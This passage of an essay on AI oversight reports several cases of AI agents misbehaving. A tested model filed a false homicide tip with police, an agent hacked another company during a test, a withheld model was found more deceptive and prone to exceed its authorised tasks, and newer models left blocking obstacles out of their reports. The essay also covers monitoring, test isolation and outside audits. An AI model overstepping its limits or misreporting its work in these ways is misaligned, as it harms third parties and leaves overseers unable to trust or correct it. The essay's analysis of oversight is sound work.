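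After finding the tip, Anthropic told the police that it had ended the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. The cutoff had previously applied only to cybersecurity and some other high-risk tests. The company dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline, and began to fix or remove training exercises that encourage models to work around restrictions. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that many of the internet-connected tests were still suspended in November, and that those that needed the web had real-time monitoring.

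The cutoff is the strongest of these measures because it works even if nobody notices that a model is misbehaving. The monitoring is less certain. In a test, Anthropic's new blocking measures stopped every case it had reported, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence about new ones. Anthropic also announced no change to web access in the products it sells, so its customers' agents can still fill in forms.

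Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that responds when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. This means someone receives the warning, which did not happen in the July transcript. However, the model in the July test was supposed to be on the web, so its internet access would not have been unexpected. Catching a false tip requires a different rule, such as having an agent ask a person before it sends anything to a real organisation.

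### A release that had to wait for test results

On 28 September, the day Anthropic discovered the tip, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

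OpenAI had a deadline, people responsible for the decision, and a standard that the model could fail, so somebody had to read the results before October. Anthropic's July test was meant to produce and carry out example tasks, and no decision seems to have depended on how the model behaved during the test. Amsterdam's officials, who had set their conditions before the pilot, were in a position similar to OpenAI's when they ended Smart Check.

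The contrast is between two kinds of record, not between a careful company and a careless one. In July, one of OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that this surprised officials, and that OpenAI said on 18 August it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. X-Risk Daily also reports that OpenAI had paused parts of Astra's development on 7 August, after internal tests found large advances in coding and cybersecurity. So OpenAI acted on results it had arranged to examine, and was also surprised by an event during a test, much as Anthropic was.

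Delaying a product is expensive, which makes it more likely that the tests influenced OpenAI. But the company was under pressure after the Hugging Face incident, and a single refusal does not show how strict its standard is or how often a model narrowly passes. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as saying that the problem goes deeper than particular rules, to the companies' culture. Even a required pre-release test that works well can leave out everything that happens at other times, including during the tests themselves.

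### What an AI agent may leave out of its report

Managers usually read the summary an agent writes when it finishes, and few read the transcript. In November, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

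Suppose a manager at a lender asks an agent for a summary comparing this year's complaints with last year's. There were 100 complaints in every month of both years, but the file for this March is missing. The agent adds up the other 11 months and reports that complaints fell by about 8 per cent, from 1,200 to 1,100. It added correctly, and nothing in the summary would make the manager suspicious. The agent's log would show that it tried and failed to open a file, but the manager asked for a summary to avoid reading the log.

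Omissions also distort comparisons between models. The number of obstacles a manager hears about is

reported obstacles = actual obstacles × share that the agent mentions

If an older model meets 100 obstacles and mentions 80 per cent of them, she hears about 80. If a newer one meets 90 and mentions 60 per cent, she hears about 54. She would think that obstacles had fallen by a third, when they had fallen by a tenth. (These figures are invented, since the point is only that fewer reported problems can mean less reporting.)

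An omission need not be deceptive. The agent may not have registered that the missing file mattered, in which case even a candid agent could not have reported the problem. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Any company could easily ask its agents to list what they could not do. But the list would still come from the agent, so the lender could check it with an ordinary program that counts the files the agent should have opened and those it did open.

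The lender could also measure the problem by removing a file from each of 50 practice tasks. If the agent mentioned the missing file in 45 of its reports, its true rate of reporting missing files would probably be between 79 and 96 per cent. The manager would then know roughly how far to trust a report that mentions no difficulties.

### What builders want to see

Reading everything is not a practical alternative, especially when several agents work together. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, and five had other roles, such as designer or product manager.

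The builders wanted to see what each agent was working on and what information it had when it made a decision, because false information could enter at that point. They also wanted a log of what the agents had looked up, why they had chosen a particular tool, and what messages they had exchanged. For ordinary users, they preferred a short explanation of what the system could and could not do. Some suggested diagrams or a group chat where a user could follow the agents' conversation.

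One participant complained that the agents "talk a lot", which made it very hard to keep track of them. He or she wanted a way to jump to the relevant part of the conversation. The number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of agents:

pairs of agents = *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Three agents form three pairs, and ten form 45. If each pair exchanges 20 messages on a task, a team of three produces 60 messages and a team of ten produces 900. At ten seconds per message, reading them takes ten minutes for the team of three and two and a half hours for the team of ten. In practice, not every agent talks to every other one, but the log still grows with each agent a builder adds.

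Reading a random sample is less useful here than for the insurer, because serious incidents are much rarer than wrongly refused claims. If only one transcript in 10,000 contains a serious incident, a random sample of 200 has about a 2 per cent chance of including one. Finding rare incidents requires a filter that selects risky actions, such as sending a form, and someone with time to look at what it selects.

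Another participant said that developers usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong. Anthropic's experience fits this, since its transcript let the company quote the false tip word for word in October but hadn't prevented anything in July. The study's title comes from a participant who saw a catch-22. People need to see what a system does before they can rely on it for long, but early users first want proof that it works, so developers may put off building ways to check it until others already depend on it.

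Naik and colleagues studied thirteen volunteers from one company, who cannot represent the industry. They recorded opinions rather than whether any log had helped to fix a fault, and they deliberately excluded senior executives. The study is therefore better evidence of what builders need to find bugs than of what an accountable principal needs to decide whether to stop a system.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

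METR, an outside organization in Berkeley, California, that is funded by donations, has reviewed parts of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

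Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk that a model might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developers did not intend, which Anthropic judged to be low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither.

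Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or training. That reassurance will weaken as the models become more capable. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The criticism of the methods is the more important part. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high. The company's methods give the answer "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, but also 70 per cent of the time when it is high. After hearing "low", the outsider should still put the chance of high risk at

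(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 7.6 per cent

If the methods missed a high risk only 10 per cent of the time, the same answer would lower the figure to 1.2 per cent. A correct assessment can therefore still give outsiders little reason to believe it.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of the public version would conclude. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them. Jurkovic and colleagues could still tell the public whether the withheld evidence made the monitoring look stronger or weaker, which is probably the most useful thing a reviewer with confidential access can do.

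METR had much more access for its next project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over about 11 weeks it received internal data and interviewed staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold. The public saw less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and state that redactions had affected them, but readers cannot check the reasoning. They have to trust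 the reviewer, as they would under de Laat's proposal to give full information only to oversight bodies.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) disputes that METR deserves that trust. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing, employee-like access, and had compared them to supervisors working inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them, ties that might require an accountant to decline an audit.

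METR's October review answers part of this, because a reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably not have called the company's report far from adequate. METR has also had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support one of its conclusions, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic also discovered its fourth break-in while preparing transcripts for METR. Knowing that an outsider would look seems to have been useful in itself, as with Olken's road builders.

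Gyges is still right about authority. A bank supervisor can demand documents and impose penalties, whereas METR depends on Anthropic for access and can do little except publish. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, has more power because it can demand an outside audit of the risk reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it had not asked for one.
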